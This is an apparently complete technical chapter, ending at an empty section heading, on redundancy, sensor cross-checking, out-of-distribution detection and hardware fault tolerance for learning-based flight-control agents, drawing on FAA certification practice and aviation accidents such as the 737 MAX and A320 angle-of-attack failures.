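# Redundancy and Fault Tolerance for Learning-Based Decision Agents in Aviation

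## Learning-based flight agents, the stresses on them and the reliability aviation demands

A learning-based flight agent is software trained to decide how an aircraft should move. Engineers call any trained part of a system a learning-enabled component, and they reserve "agent" for the component that picks actions, such as a motor speed, an elevator angle, a turn away from traffic, or a new route. The agent picks actions using its policy, a function (usually a neural network) that takes in a description of the current situation and returns an action. Training adjusts the numbers inside that function, using either recorded examples or trial and error guided by a score.

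According to Goodloe in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, aerospace engineers have two reasons for using learned components. Some tasks, such as recognising objects in a camera image, have no good conventional solution because nobody knows how to specify precisely what the software should do. Other tasks have a conventional solution, but a learned version may run better. For instance, a learned fuel-management system might need far less computing power. In both cases, the component has to keep working when the aircraft's sensors, computers or control surfaces fail, and in whatever weather the aircraft encounters. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep a function safe under those conditions. Aviation has long experience with it, mostly from before learned software.

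### One decision cycle and where stress enters it

Imagine a small uncrewed aircraft descending towards a landing pad in gusty wind, with a policy that acts fifty times a second. On each pass the sensors take readings. A state estimator, normally a conventional filter, merges the readings into a best guess of position, speed and attitude. The policy maps that guess to an action, the flight computer turns the action into motor commands within set limits, and the motors respond. In symbols, with $x_t$ for the true state of the aircraft at step $t$:

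$$y_t = h(x_t) + v_t \qquad \hat{x}_t = g(\hat{x}_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, y_t)$$

$$a_t = \pi(\hat{x}_t) \qquad u_t = c(a_t) \qquad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

Here $y_t$ stands for the sensor readings, $v_t$ for sensor noise, $\hat{x}_t$ for the estimate, $\pi$ for the policy, $a_t$ for its action, $u_t$ for the command and $w_t$ for wind and other disturbances. Some agents feed camera images straight to the policy and have no separate estimator. In both designs the policy works from readings or estimates, never from the true state.

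An operational stress is any condition in service that degrades one of these steps. Ice in an airspeed probe or glare on a camera corrupts $y_t$, and the estimator may spread the error to quantities that the sensor doesn't measure. Radiation can flip a bit in the flight computer's memory and change $\pi$ for one cycle or for the rest of the flight. A slow or broken data link makes $u_t$ arrive late or not at all. A cracked propeller or a jammed control surface alters $f$, so a command no longer has the effect it had in training. A violent gust makes $w_t$ large.

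Another stress can arise even when no part is broken. The estimate can be accurate and still describe a situation unlike anything in the training data, which engineers call an out-of-distribution input. The network will still produce an output, but training has given the policy no sound basis for it.

*Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) sorts 458 papers on drones by the threats they address. Its scheme has six branches: energy, network, hardware, software, environment and operations, the last covering human error and neglected maintenance. It has no branch for unfamiliar input. Lost network connections came up most, with 330 mentions, but this measures what researchers write about, not how often drones fail, and the search favoured papers on networks and computing. Zhang and colleagues note that a delay of 300 milliseconds might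 leave an automated mapping flight unaffected but make manual control erratic and dangerous. With the same delay, the landing aircraft described above would be acting on observations fifteen cycles old.

Because the steps form a loop, a problem in one step usually spreads to others. A late command lets the aircraft drift, the next reading records the drift, and the policy reacts to a situation that its own late command helped to create. One stress can also cause another. A drone uses extra energy to stabilise itself in strong wind, so wind early in a flight can leave the battery low by the end.

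Regulators limit the stress that a design must withstand. In August 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reissued its guidance on how makers of large airliners can show that their systems are safe. Under this guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an applicant considers turbulence, lightning, precipitation and strong radio fields outside the aircraft, and vibration, heat from neighbouring equipment, spilled fluids and variations in electrical power inside it. The applicant considers outside conditions only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent have established. Older FAA guidance for small aeroplanes gives volcanic ash as an example of a condition beyond the limit, because ash clouds are foreseeable but no aeroplane with current technology can fly safely in one. For a learned agent, the range of the training data is separate from the certified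 envelope, and the two coincide only if the developer makes sure they do.

### Broken parts and wrong choices

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, where each can lead to the next. A fault is a cause, such as a flipped bit or a blocked probe. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, such as an airspeed estimate that is 20 knots too high. A failure is wrong behaviour at the output, such as the aircraft pitching up when it should not. Fault tolerance means stopping this sequence before it reaches a failure. The FAA uses "error" differently, to mean a mistake by a person, whether a pilot, a mechanic or a designer. Such errors may cause failures but are not themselves failures.

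Engineers can usually tell where conventional software has failed because somebody wrote down what it should do. In Goodloe's formal definition, a program is correct with respect to an initial condition $\psi$ and a requirement $\varphi$ if running it from any state where $\psi$ holds ends in a state where $\varphi$ holds. Any other behaviour is undesired, and a tester can recognise it. A learned component often has no $\varphi$. Its developers instead have a large set of examples, which do not define the right answer for inputs outside the set.

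An agent can fail even when every part of it works as built. For example, its memory, arithmetic and sensors might all be working correctly when the policy commands a descent rate that will break the landing gear, because training never covered that combination of wind and weight. Since the fault comes from training, every copy of the policy has it.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. In triple modular redundancy, three computers do the same job and a voter, the component that combines their outputs, takes the majority or middle value. Suppose that each computer fails independently with probability $p$ during a one-hour flight, and that the voter is perfect. The arrangement is lost only if at least two computers fail, which has probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, or about $3p^2$. With $p = 10^{-5}$ that comes to $3 \times 10^{-10}$. Now let $q$ be the probability of meeting, in the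 same hour, a situation where the correctly computed policy makes a disastrous choice. All three computers make that choice together and the voter passes it on unanimously. The total is now roughly

$$P \approx 3p^2 + q,$$

and if $q$ is $10^{-6}$, so, very nearly, is the total. Adding a fourth or fifth computer shrinks the part of the sum that was already negligible.

### Redundancy and its limits

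The FAA defines redundancy as the presence of more than one independent means of accomplishing a function. Independence is hard to achieve because one shared cause can disable several redundant channels at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The FAA's examples include a localised fire, a lost power supply, fluid contamination, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements or design. The agency also counts multiple failures as a single failure unless they can be shown to be independent of one another. By that standard, three copies of one network offer no protection against a flaw in its training, even if they run on separate hardware.

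Dissimilar redundancy is the usual way to guard against failures with a shared cause. Its channels are built differently, for example with another type of sensor, another processor or software from another team, so they are less likely to contain the same fault. For learned policies, the equivalent would be models with different training data or structure, or a learned policy paired with a conventional controller. Designers should measure how different such channels are, since two networks trained on the same flights may well fail in the same situations.

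Redundancy can also be lost through latent failures, which nothing detects or announces when they happen. If a standby computer fails this way, the aircraft keeps flying normally but has one less layer of protection than its designers assumed. Any safeguard that is usually idle can fail this way, so the FAA wants applicants to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise to limit how long they can persist by running automatic checks at power-up or before the first flight of the day.

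After a fault, a fail-safe system stops or returns to a safe condition, while a fail-operational one continues its function. A train can stop, but an aeroplane at cruising height cannot, so the functions that keep it flying must be fail-operational at least until it lands. Small drones have more fail-safe options, and most return home or hover in place when they lose their control link. Whether these responses are safe depends on the situation. Zhang and colleagues describe a drone that loses contact behind a tall building, hovers there as designed until its battery runs out, and crashes.

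"Fail-safe" has a wider meaning in airliner certification. Under the FAA's fail-safe design concept, the designer assumes that any single element will fail on any given flight, however improbable that is, and shows that the result is not catastrophic. The designer also considers further failures on the same flight. The FAA lists eleven techniques, including redundancy, isolation between channels, crew warnings, safety margins and designs that steer a failure towards a harmless outcome, and says that one technique alone is seldom adequate.

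### How rare a failure has to be

In aviation, the permitted frequency of a failure depends on its consequences. Safety analysts assess failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as "total loss of pitch control during landing". The table gives the FAA's targets for transport-category aeroplanes, essentially large airliners and business jets, alongside its 2011 figures for the lightest class of small aeroplane, typically a single-engine piston aircraft weighing 6,000 pounds or less.

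| Severity | Typical consequence | Transport category, per flight hour | Lightest small aeroplanes, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly reduced margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ |

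Each number is an order-of-magnitude upper limit on the average probability per flight hour, which is the number of occurrences expected over the life of the whole fleet divided by its total flight hours. The FAA asks that a condition confined to one phase of flight meet the target in that phase, so cruise hours don't count toward the average for an agent that works only during landing.

The 10⁻⁹ target dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems combined. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The target is therefore based on rough estimates and applies to each failure condition separately. The FAA does not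 treat it as an accident-rate goal or accept it alone as proof of safety. A catastrophic condition must be this improbable and must also not result from any single failure.

For small aeroplanes, the FAA repeated the reasoning with other inputs: one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, a tenth of them due to systems, and ten catastrophic conditions per aircraft, which yields 10⁻⁶. The intermediate classes of small aeroplane have targets of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ for catastrophic failures, and commuter aeroplanes return to 10⁻⁹. Regulators decide separately for newer kinds of aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency plans to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. The FAA's *Type Certification—Powered-lift* (2025) sets out criteria for certain aircraft that take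 off vertically and cruise on wings. The required reliability therefore depends on the type of aircraft and the severity of the failure, and a claim that a learned agent has "aviation-grade reliability" means little without both.

Such probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random, but not design mistakes, which are present from the first flight and show up only under certain conditions. For complex systems, where testing every state is impossible, the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. A design assurance level (regulators also say "development assurance level") grades the rigour of that work from A, the strictest, to E. In commuter aeroplanes, a primary system typically needs level A if its failure would be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor.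 For the lightest class of aeroplane, the FAA typically asks only for level C even where the failure would be catastrophic.

The level determines what a developer must do and show. At the top level for software, developers must show, among other things, that their tests have driven every decision in the code, and every condition within each decision, to each possible outcome. Such tests reveal little about a neural network because it has few meaningful branches. Goodloe observes that the analogous test, activating every neuron, is easy to achieve and not very informative. The level still indicates how much assurance the function needs, but the usual ways of demonstrating that assurance do not carry over to neural networks. New standards for machine learning try to resolve this problem.

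### What it means to perform consistently

In reliability engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This definition assumes that people agree on what counts as a failure and know the range of demands the system will face. Those assumptions hold fairly well for a landing controller with a certified envelope, but not for a general-purpose assistant built on a language model. This mismatch was the starting point for the most detailed recent attempt to measure consistency in AI agents.

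*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, measured with twelve metrics. It tests 15 language models acting as agents on two sets of tasks. One involves web research and file handling, and the other simulates airline customer service, including bookings and refunds. None of the tasks involve flying, so the results are not direct evidence about flight controllers, but the definitions transfer well to them.

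Consistency asks whether the same task under the same conditions ends the same way. The researchers ran each task five times and, from the share of successes $\hat{p}$, computed

$$C = (2\hat{p} - 1)^2,$$

averaged over tasks. Five successes score 1, as do five failures. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that always fails is thus perfectly consistent, which sounds perverse but has a practical side, since engineers can fence off a task that always fails. Further metrics compare the sequence of actions and the computing effort between runs.

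Robustness is the success rate under disturbance divided by the success rate without it, capped at 1. The disturbances were injected faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Its summary score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence (from 0 to 1) and outcome (0 or 1). Safety is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a rule and the average severity of the breach. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because they reasoned that an average would hide a rare disaster.

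For the landing aircraft, consistency would be the spread of touchdown points over repeated approaches in the same wind, and robustness the share of good landings that stay good when a sensor fails or a command is delayed. Predictability would be whether some signal gives warning before a bad landing, and safety how severe the bad landings are. A fixed network with fixed arithmetic returns the same action for identical inputs, so the variation in flight comes from noise and weather, and the relevant property is local robustness. Goodloe's definition for a classifier $N$ at an input $x_0$ requires every input $x$ with $\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \delta$ to receive the same label, $N(x) = N(x_0)$. A controller with continuous outputs needs a corresponding bound on how much its action may change.

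The main finding was that reliability had risen much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because scores for robustness to injected faults were already between 0.81 and 1.00 and had little room to rise. Outcome consistency is more informative. It ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, and the least accurate agent scores 0.80, higher than most of the others, because it fails so consistently. These figures use a corrected formula; the preprint's formula scored every task with mixed results as zero.

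Two other results matter for any design that relies on an agent to signal when it is in trouble. The language agents coped well with broken tools but less evenly with reworded instructions, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so tolerance of one kind of disturbance was a poor guide to tolerance of another. Newer models' average confidence came closer to their average success, but their confidence did not reliably distinguish the tasks they would fail from those they would complete. On the tracker's scale for this ability, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is the top score, the most accurate agent reached 0.54.

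Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge limits of their study, including that they used only two benchmarks and had a language model judge safety violations. They had cut one benchmark to 26 tasks after other researchers found errors in the rest. For aviation, the larger limit is that the metrics can't measure very low failure rates. An agent that succeeds in five out of five runs gets a perfect consistency score, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could be as high as 45%. These metrics can rank agents and expose fragile ones early, but the failure rates in the table above are many orders of magnitude lower than they can measure.

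## Checking sensor data before the agent acts on it

A false reading can lead to a dangerous command even when the policy and its computer are working correctly. Aircraft designers therefore put checks between the sensors and the software that uses their data. Most of these checks are older than learned software and work the same way with it. A learned policy also needs a newer kind of check that detects out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike its training data.

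### Comparing redundant sensors

The electronics in each sensor's channel first test the circuit for breaks and short circuits, then label the reading valid or failed. The FAA's (2020) review of the Boeing 737 MAX points out that this test misses faults that leave the circuit intact, such as a vane bent by a bird strike or a sensor calibrated wrongly in a workshop. The false readings are still labeled valid, so detecting them requires comparing them with other data.

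With three sensors, the computer commonly uses the middle value, because one extreme reading can shift an average a long way. If three airspeed probes read 119, 121 and 95 knots, the middle value is 119, while the average is about 112. The computer then compares each probe's reading with the middle value. If the difference exceeds a threshold (say 10 knots) for longer than a persistence time (say one second), the computer stops using that probe. The persistence time keeps a brief gust or electrical spike from disabling a healthy sensor.

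Now suppose ice also blocks the first probe, which then reads 95 knots. The readings are 95, 121 and 95, so the voter selects 95. The only good probe is 26 knots from the selected value, and after a second the computer rejects it. An agent holding its approach speed would then try to accelerate an aircraft that is already fast enough. This happens even though the logic works as designed, because it assumes that the majority is right, and ice can affect several probes at once.

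Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. The usual response is to switch off the function that needs them, which is fail-safe but not fail-operational.

### One sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs, and on both, false data from one sensor triggered the automatic Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The sensor measured angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, and MCAS responded to high values by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

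On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor had left a repair shop with a calibration error that nobody caught. MCAS responded to the persistent false reading with repeated commands. Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes about nine seconds. Whenever the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switch, MCAS reset and issued another command five seconds after they released the switch. It did not account for how far the stabiliser had already moved, so the commands added up until the elevator alone could not counter them.

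Indonesia's accident investigators found that reliance on one sensor had made MCAS vulnerable. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, they also found that the malfunction had been classed as "major" during design because of incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond. The classification matters because the FAA's ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions, not major ones.

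Boeing's revised software compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Boeing based that figure on the sensors' mechanical and electrical tolerances and on brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The software also allows only one activation each time the angle rises, and it limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser so that the pilots keep enough elevator control.

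*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the larger 737 MAX 10 in October 2026 with an "enhanced" angle-of-attack system, and that existing MAX aircraft must have protection against erroneous angle-of-attack data by October 2029. The US law behind these changes describes the system as "synthetic", the industry's usual term for a value calculated from other measurements.

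### Two bad sensors against a good one

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320 with three angle-of-attack sensors, was on a check flight near Perpignan, in southern France. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes how water inside two of the sensors froze during cruise and held both vanes still. The frozen readings were 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to extracts from the final report by the French investigation bureau, the BEA, reproduced by Albright. The monitoring system gave no warning because the vanes had stopped almost together and at nearly the same angle.

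The A320's computers normally prevent a stall. The crew planned to test this protection by slowing down until it activated. Airbus's manual placed the test at about 14,000 feet, but the crew improvised it at about 4,000. Because two sensors were stuck at a cruise angle, the protection never activated. The third sensor was still working and triggered a stall warning at 99 knots. By then the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up, and nobody moved it back. The crew lost control, and the recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning. All seven people on board died.

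The same kind of fault can make the protection activate when it should not. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees. The angle at which the protection activates falls as the aircraft flies faster. Near 31,000 feet, this angle reached 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading, and when the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down. According to the German investigation bureau, BFU (2015), the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The crew levelled off about 4,000 feet lower but had to keep pulling back on the stick until they switched off one of the bad channels nearly an hour later.

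About a minute into the upset, the computers had rejected the good sensor. They compared each reading with the average of all three. If the two frozen sensors read $f$ and the good one reads $x$, the average is $(2f + x)/3$, and the distances from it are

$$|x - \text{average}| = \tfrac{2}{3}|x - f| \qquad |f - \text{average}| = \tfrac{1}{3}|x - f|.$$

The good sensor is always twice as far from the average as the frozen ones, so it always crosses the threshold first.

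Airbus first issued an emergency procedure in which the crew switched off two of the three air-data units, deliberately giving up the protection. EASA's *AD 2015-0135R3*, a mandatory directive from the European regulator, later let airlines drop the procedure for certain combinations of sensors and flight computers. Adding more sensors of the same design would not have been a dependable fix, because they can all fail together. The U.S. Department of Transportation published a directive for the larger Airbus A330 and A340 after every angle-of-attack sensor on one aircraft became blocked during a climb.

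### Predicting what a sensor should read

One calculation on Flight 888T did reveal the problem. A computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. When the two results diverged, a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it.

Engineers call this kind of check analytical redundancy. Instead of adding another sensor, the designer predicts the reading from a model and from other measurements. The difference between the reading $y_t$ and the prediction $\hat{y}_t$ is the residual, which the computer compares with its normal spread $\sigma$:

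$$r_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t \qquad \text{alarm if } |r_t| > k\sigma \text{ for longer than the persistence time.}$$

In the airspeed example, suppose satellite navigation gives a ground speed of 110 knots and the headwind is 10 knots, so the predicted airspeed is 120 knots. If this prediction is typically off by 4 knots, the readings from the two iced probes differ from it by more than six times the typical error, while the third probe's reading of 121 knots differs by only 1 knot. The computer can now keep the minority reading and reject the other two.

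The prediction must not depend on the sensor under test. If the wind estimate came from the iced probes, it would include their error and the residuals would look normal. The model must also be accurate in the current conditions. Damage or ice on the wing changes the relation between lift and angle of attack, so the model may produce a large residual even when the sensor is correct.

### Missed faults and false alarms

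The choice of $k$ sets how many faults the check misses and how many false alarms it raises. The table assumes normally distributed errors with $\sigma$ = 4 knots, 50 independent checks a second and no persistence time.

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | Chance that one check catches a 16-knot error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 knots ($k$ = 3) | 486 | 84% |
| 16 knots ($k$ = 4) | 11 | 50% |
| 20 knots ($k$ = 5) | 0.1 | 16% |

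Requiring an error to persist before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If the alarm requires three consecutive readings beyond 12 knots, the calculated rate of false alarms drops from 486 an hour to about one in 280 hours, and the alarm is delayed by a few hundredths of a second. The improvement is much smaller on real aircraft because a gust lasts far longer than the fiftieth of a second between readings, so consecutive errors tend to occur together. Designers therefore choose persistence times of seconds.

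Waiting to confirm a fault uses up part of the time available for recovery. A two-second wait would have let a false MCAS command move the stabiliser by about half a degree, and a ten-second wait would have let the whole command finish. The designer has to show that the total time to detect, confirm and respond to a fault is shorter than the time the fault takes to become dangerous.

Designers can also derive a threshold by adding up known sources of error. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues give an example in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, taken from the industry standard for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft. These systems rely heavily on ADS-B, a radio service through which aircraft broadcast their own positions. A broadcast can be wrong or forged, so a system may manoeuvre automatically only if a second sensor has confirmed the position.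 The two sources must agree to within 0.25 nautical miles in range and 200 feet in altitude, and the system must repeat the check every ten seconds.

The range tolerance allows for six errors: 185 metres in each aircraft's position, 69 in the second sensor's range, 77 and 185 from delays, and 145 from processing. The standard combines them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 367 metres, or about 0.2 nautical miles, compared with a plain sum of 846 metres. This method is valid only if the errors are independent.

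### Interference with satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation can defeat this assumption, because both aircraft normally get their positions from it. Jamming hides the satellites' weak signals in noise. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, from which a receiver calculates a false position or time. Airline crews now regularly encounter both near conflict zones, including around the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean. One transmitter can affect every receiver on an aircraft, so three receivers may agree on the same false position, and a voter will accept it.

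Jamming is usually easy to detect because the position disappears or its reported quality collapses. Crude spoofing makes the position jump, which creates a large difference, or residual, between it and the estimate from the inertial system, which tracks movement with accelerometers and gyroscopes. Slow spoofing is harder to detect because each new residual is small if the navigation filter keeps correcting its inertial estimate to match the false position. If that position drifts by one metre per second, the filter's estimate will be 600 metres off after ten minutes.

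To guard against this, designers can run a second inertial estimate without satellite corrections and compare the two over several minutes. An airliner's inertial system drifts by roughly a nautical mile per hour, or half a metre per second, so this comparison cannot reliably detect an error that grows more slowly than that. Equipment that works on a different principle gives better protection. For example, the second sensor in the ADS-B check can send a query to the other aircraft and time the reply, which gives a range that doesn't depend on satellites.

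### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The checks so far test whether a reading is correct, while an out-of-distribution detector tests whether it resembles the training data. There are three common ways to measure this resemblance.

The first is distance. A simple range check on each input is not enough, because the combination can be new even if every value is familiar. Heavy aircraft approach faster than light ones, for example, so a heavy aircraft flying slowly may be missing from the training data even though it contains plenty of heavy aircraft and plenty of slow ones. The Mahalanobis distance takes such relations into account:

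$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the training inputs and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how the inputs vary together. Suppose weight and speed have a correlation of 0.9. An aircraft that is two standard deviations heavier and two faster than average has a distance of about 2. If it is two heavier and two slower, the distance is about 9. With camera images, designers usually compute the distance on a network's internal values, because distances between raw pixels mean little.

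Reconstruction error is another measure. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and then rebuild it, should rebuild familiar runway images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy raises an alarm. This can fail on images with little detail, such as thick fog, which the network may rebuild accurately even if the training data had no fog.

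Detectors can also use the model's uncertainty, estimated from its confidence score or from how much the outputs of several models differ. But a network can give wrong outputs high confidence scores when its inputs are far from its training data.

### NASA's study of runway centreline tracking

Researchers at NASA, KBR and Boeing took a more direct approach and searched for the conditions in which a learned system fails. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) examines a network that helps an uncrewed aircraft taxi along a runway. The network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple conventional controller then steers using these estimates. The researchers ran every test in the X-Plane flight simulator, which had also supplied the training images.

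The analysis tool SYSAI runs a simulated aircraft down the runway and records how far it strays from the centreline. It fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to choose the next test, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. This reduces the number of runs needed, which matters because each run takes about three minutes.

The first tests were run in clear conditions at nine in the morning, with varied starting positions and headings. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, about half stayed within 40, and all stayed within 50. Runs that started to the left of the line did better than those that started to the right, possibly because of gaps in the training images, the camera's position or the controller's design.

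SYSAI then varied the time of day. With a 40-foot limit, performance was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than the training images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's own shadow was visible on the ground. The camera was working properly throughout, so comparing it with other cameras would not have raised an alarm.

The team also simulated dirt on the lens as a black square. The square made little difference in much of the image, but it created a high risk of failure near the horizon and close to the front wheel. An alarm for every spot of dirt would therefore stop the aircraft needlessly. Instead, the team used SYSAI to map the dangerous regions, and conventional code compares any blocked area with that map.

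A second tool, R2U2, applies such findings while the aircraft is moving. It checks rules about how signals behave over time, typically once or ten times a second. One rule raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees persists for about ten seconds. Another allows out-of-range outputs from the network if they last less than two seconds, and a third could limit such outputs to three in any 20 seconds. A follow-up by He and Schumann, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, also used the rules to choose between two networks, one of them less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt.

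The study gives good reason to test the whole system instead of the network alone, since the controller can tolerate some of the network's errors. Its evidence about the monitor is weaker because it reports no rates of missed failures or false alarms and includes no tests on a real aircraft.

### Whether the detector shares the agent's blind spots

A detector trained on the agent's data will probably share some of the agent's blind spots. If the training set contains a wrong label or a badly chosen action, the detector will treat that situation as familiar while the agent repeats the mistake. The overlap is greater if the detector uses the agent's internal values. A network trained to find a centreline may discard information about a puddle or a shadow, and a detector that works from those values cannot recover it.

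NASA's monitor avoids part of this problem because conventional code measures brightness, contrast and lens blockage, and the danger zones come from observed failures rather than similarity to the training images. However, SYSAI explores only the conditions its users choose to vary, so wet runways and snow would have to be added. The simulator also produced both the training images and the tests, so any effect it renders wrongly could mislead both the network and the monitor.

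To quantify the overlap, let $q$ again be the probability per hour that the agent meets a situation where it makes a disastrous choice, and let $c$ be the share of those situations that the detector catches in time for a safe response. The remaining risk is $q(1 - c)$. If $q$ is $10^{-6}$ and the target is $10^{-9}$, the detector has to catch 99.9% of those situations. Catching 99.9% of unfamiliar images would not be enough, because the images it misses might be the ones on which the agent fails. To support the 99.9% figure at 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 independent examples of the agent failing, drawn from the conditions it will meet in service. The detector would have to catch every one.

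## Protecting the agent's computation against hardware faults

Hardware faults in the flight computer can corrupt accurate sensor data or the policy that acts on it. Most defences against such faults predate learned software, but a neural network changes which of them are practical because it stores up to millions of numbers in memory and uses most of them for every action.

### How a bit flips

A memory chip holds each bit as an electrical state, such as a high or low voltage. Cosmic rays and particles from the Sun hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. When a neutron strikes an atom in a chip, the fragments leave a trail of electric charge. If a memory cell collects enough of that charge, its bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this a single-event upset. The cell is undamaged and works normally once the computer writes the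 right value back.

Running a chip at a lower voltage saves energy, which matters on a battery-powered drone, but it makes bit flips more likely because it narrows the gap between a bit's two states. A weaker particle strike can then flip a bit, and some cells give wrong values with no strike at all. Conventional computers typically need fewer than one wrong bit in 10¹⁵. *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022), a study of faults in drones that learn together, cites rates above one in 100 for modern memory at reduced voltage.

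Radiation causes far fewer errors than that, but the number isn't negligible. During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, radiation at 40,000 feet briefly reached almost ten times its normal level. The University of Surrey's *World-first UK space weather probes capture biggest solar radiation spike* (2025) estimates that about 60 bits per gigabyte of memory flipped per hour at the peak. If bit flips rise in proportion to radiation, the normal rate is about 6. A policy that occupies 10 megabytes would have one flip roughly every 17 hours in normal flight, or every 100 minutes at the storm's peak. Real rates vary with the type of memory.

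### From a flipped bit to a wrong action

The effect of a bit flip depends first on which bit it hits. Suppose a weight, one of the network's learned numbers, is 0.25 and is stored with one sign bit, four integer bits and eleven fraction bits. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by about 0.0005, while flipping the top integer bit adds 8. With ten integer bits and five fraction bits, flipping the top integer bit adds 512. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, one flip in the exponent can turn 0.25 into about 8.5 × 10³⁷.

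The other factor is how long the wrong value stays in use. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by its weights $w_i$ and adds the results:

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b.$$

If weight $w_k$ is wrong by $\delta$, the weighted sum is wrong by $\delta x_k$ on every cycle until the computer reloads the weight. At fifty actions a second, the agent computes 30,000 actions with the wrong weight in ten minutes. A flipped bit in a camera image lasts only a fiftieth of a second, until the next image overwrites it. A wrong weight can also alter more of the result than a wrong pixel, which affects only the area around it, because image-processing networks apply the same small filter across the whole picture.

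*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) tested these effects by fault injection, deliberately corrupting a system to see how it responds. It used two simulated tasks. In the simpler one, an agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding traps. In the other, a drone with one forward camera chooses among 25 actions to avoid obstacles indoors. The drone has no destination, and its score is the average distance it flies before hitting something. The researchers repeated each grid test 1,000 times and each drone test 100 times.

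On the grid, an error that affected a single step made almost no difference, because the agent could correct one bad move with later ones. The same kind of error in memory affected every step and lowered the success rate much more. The drone tolerated bit flips in its input images fairly well. Flips in activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next, shortened its flights more, and flips in weights shortened them even more. Permanent faults in the memory for activations made the task fail, because the computer wrote each new set of values into the same broken cells.

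The first two layers of the network were the most tolerant of faults because the steps that follow them keep only the largest value in each small area and set negative values to zero, which discards many errors. The last layer was the most vulnerable because it directly determines the action. Of three 16-bit number formats, the one with four integer bits did best because it covered the range the weights needed, and a bit flip could not produce values as extreme as in the other two.

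### Detecting and repairing corrupted data

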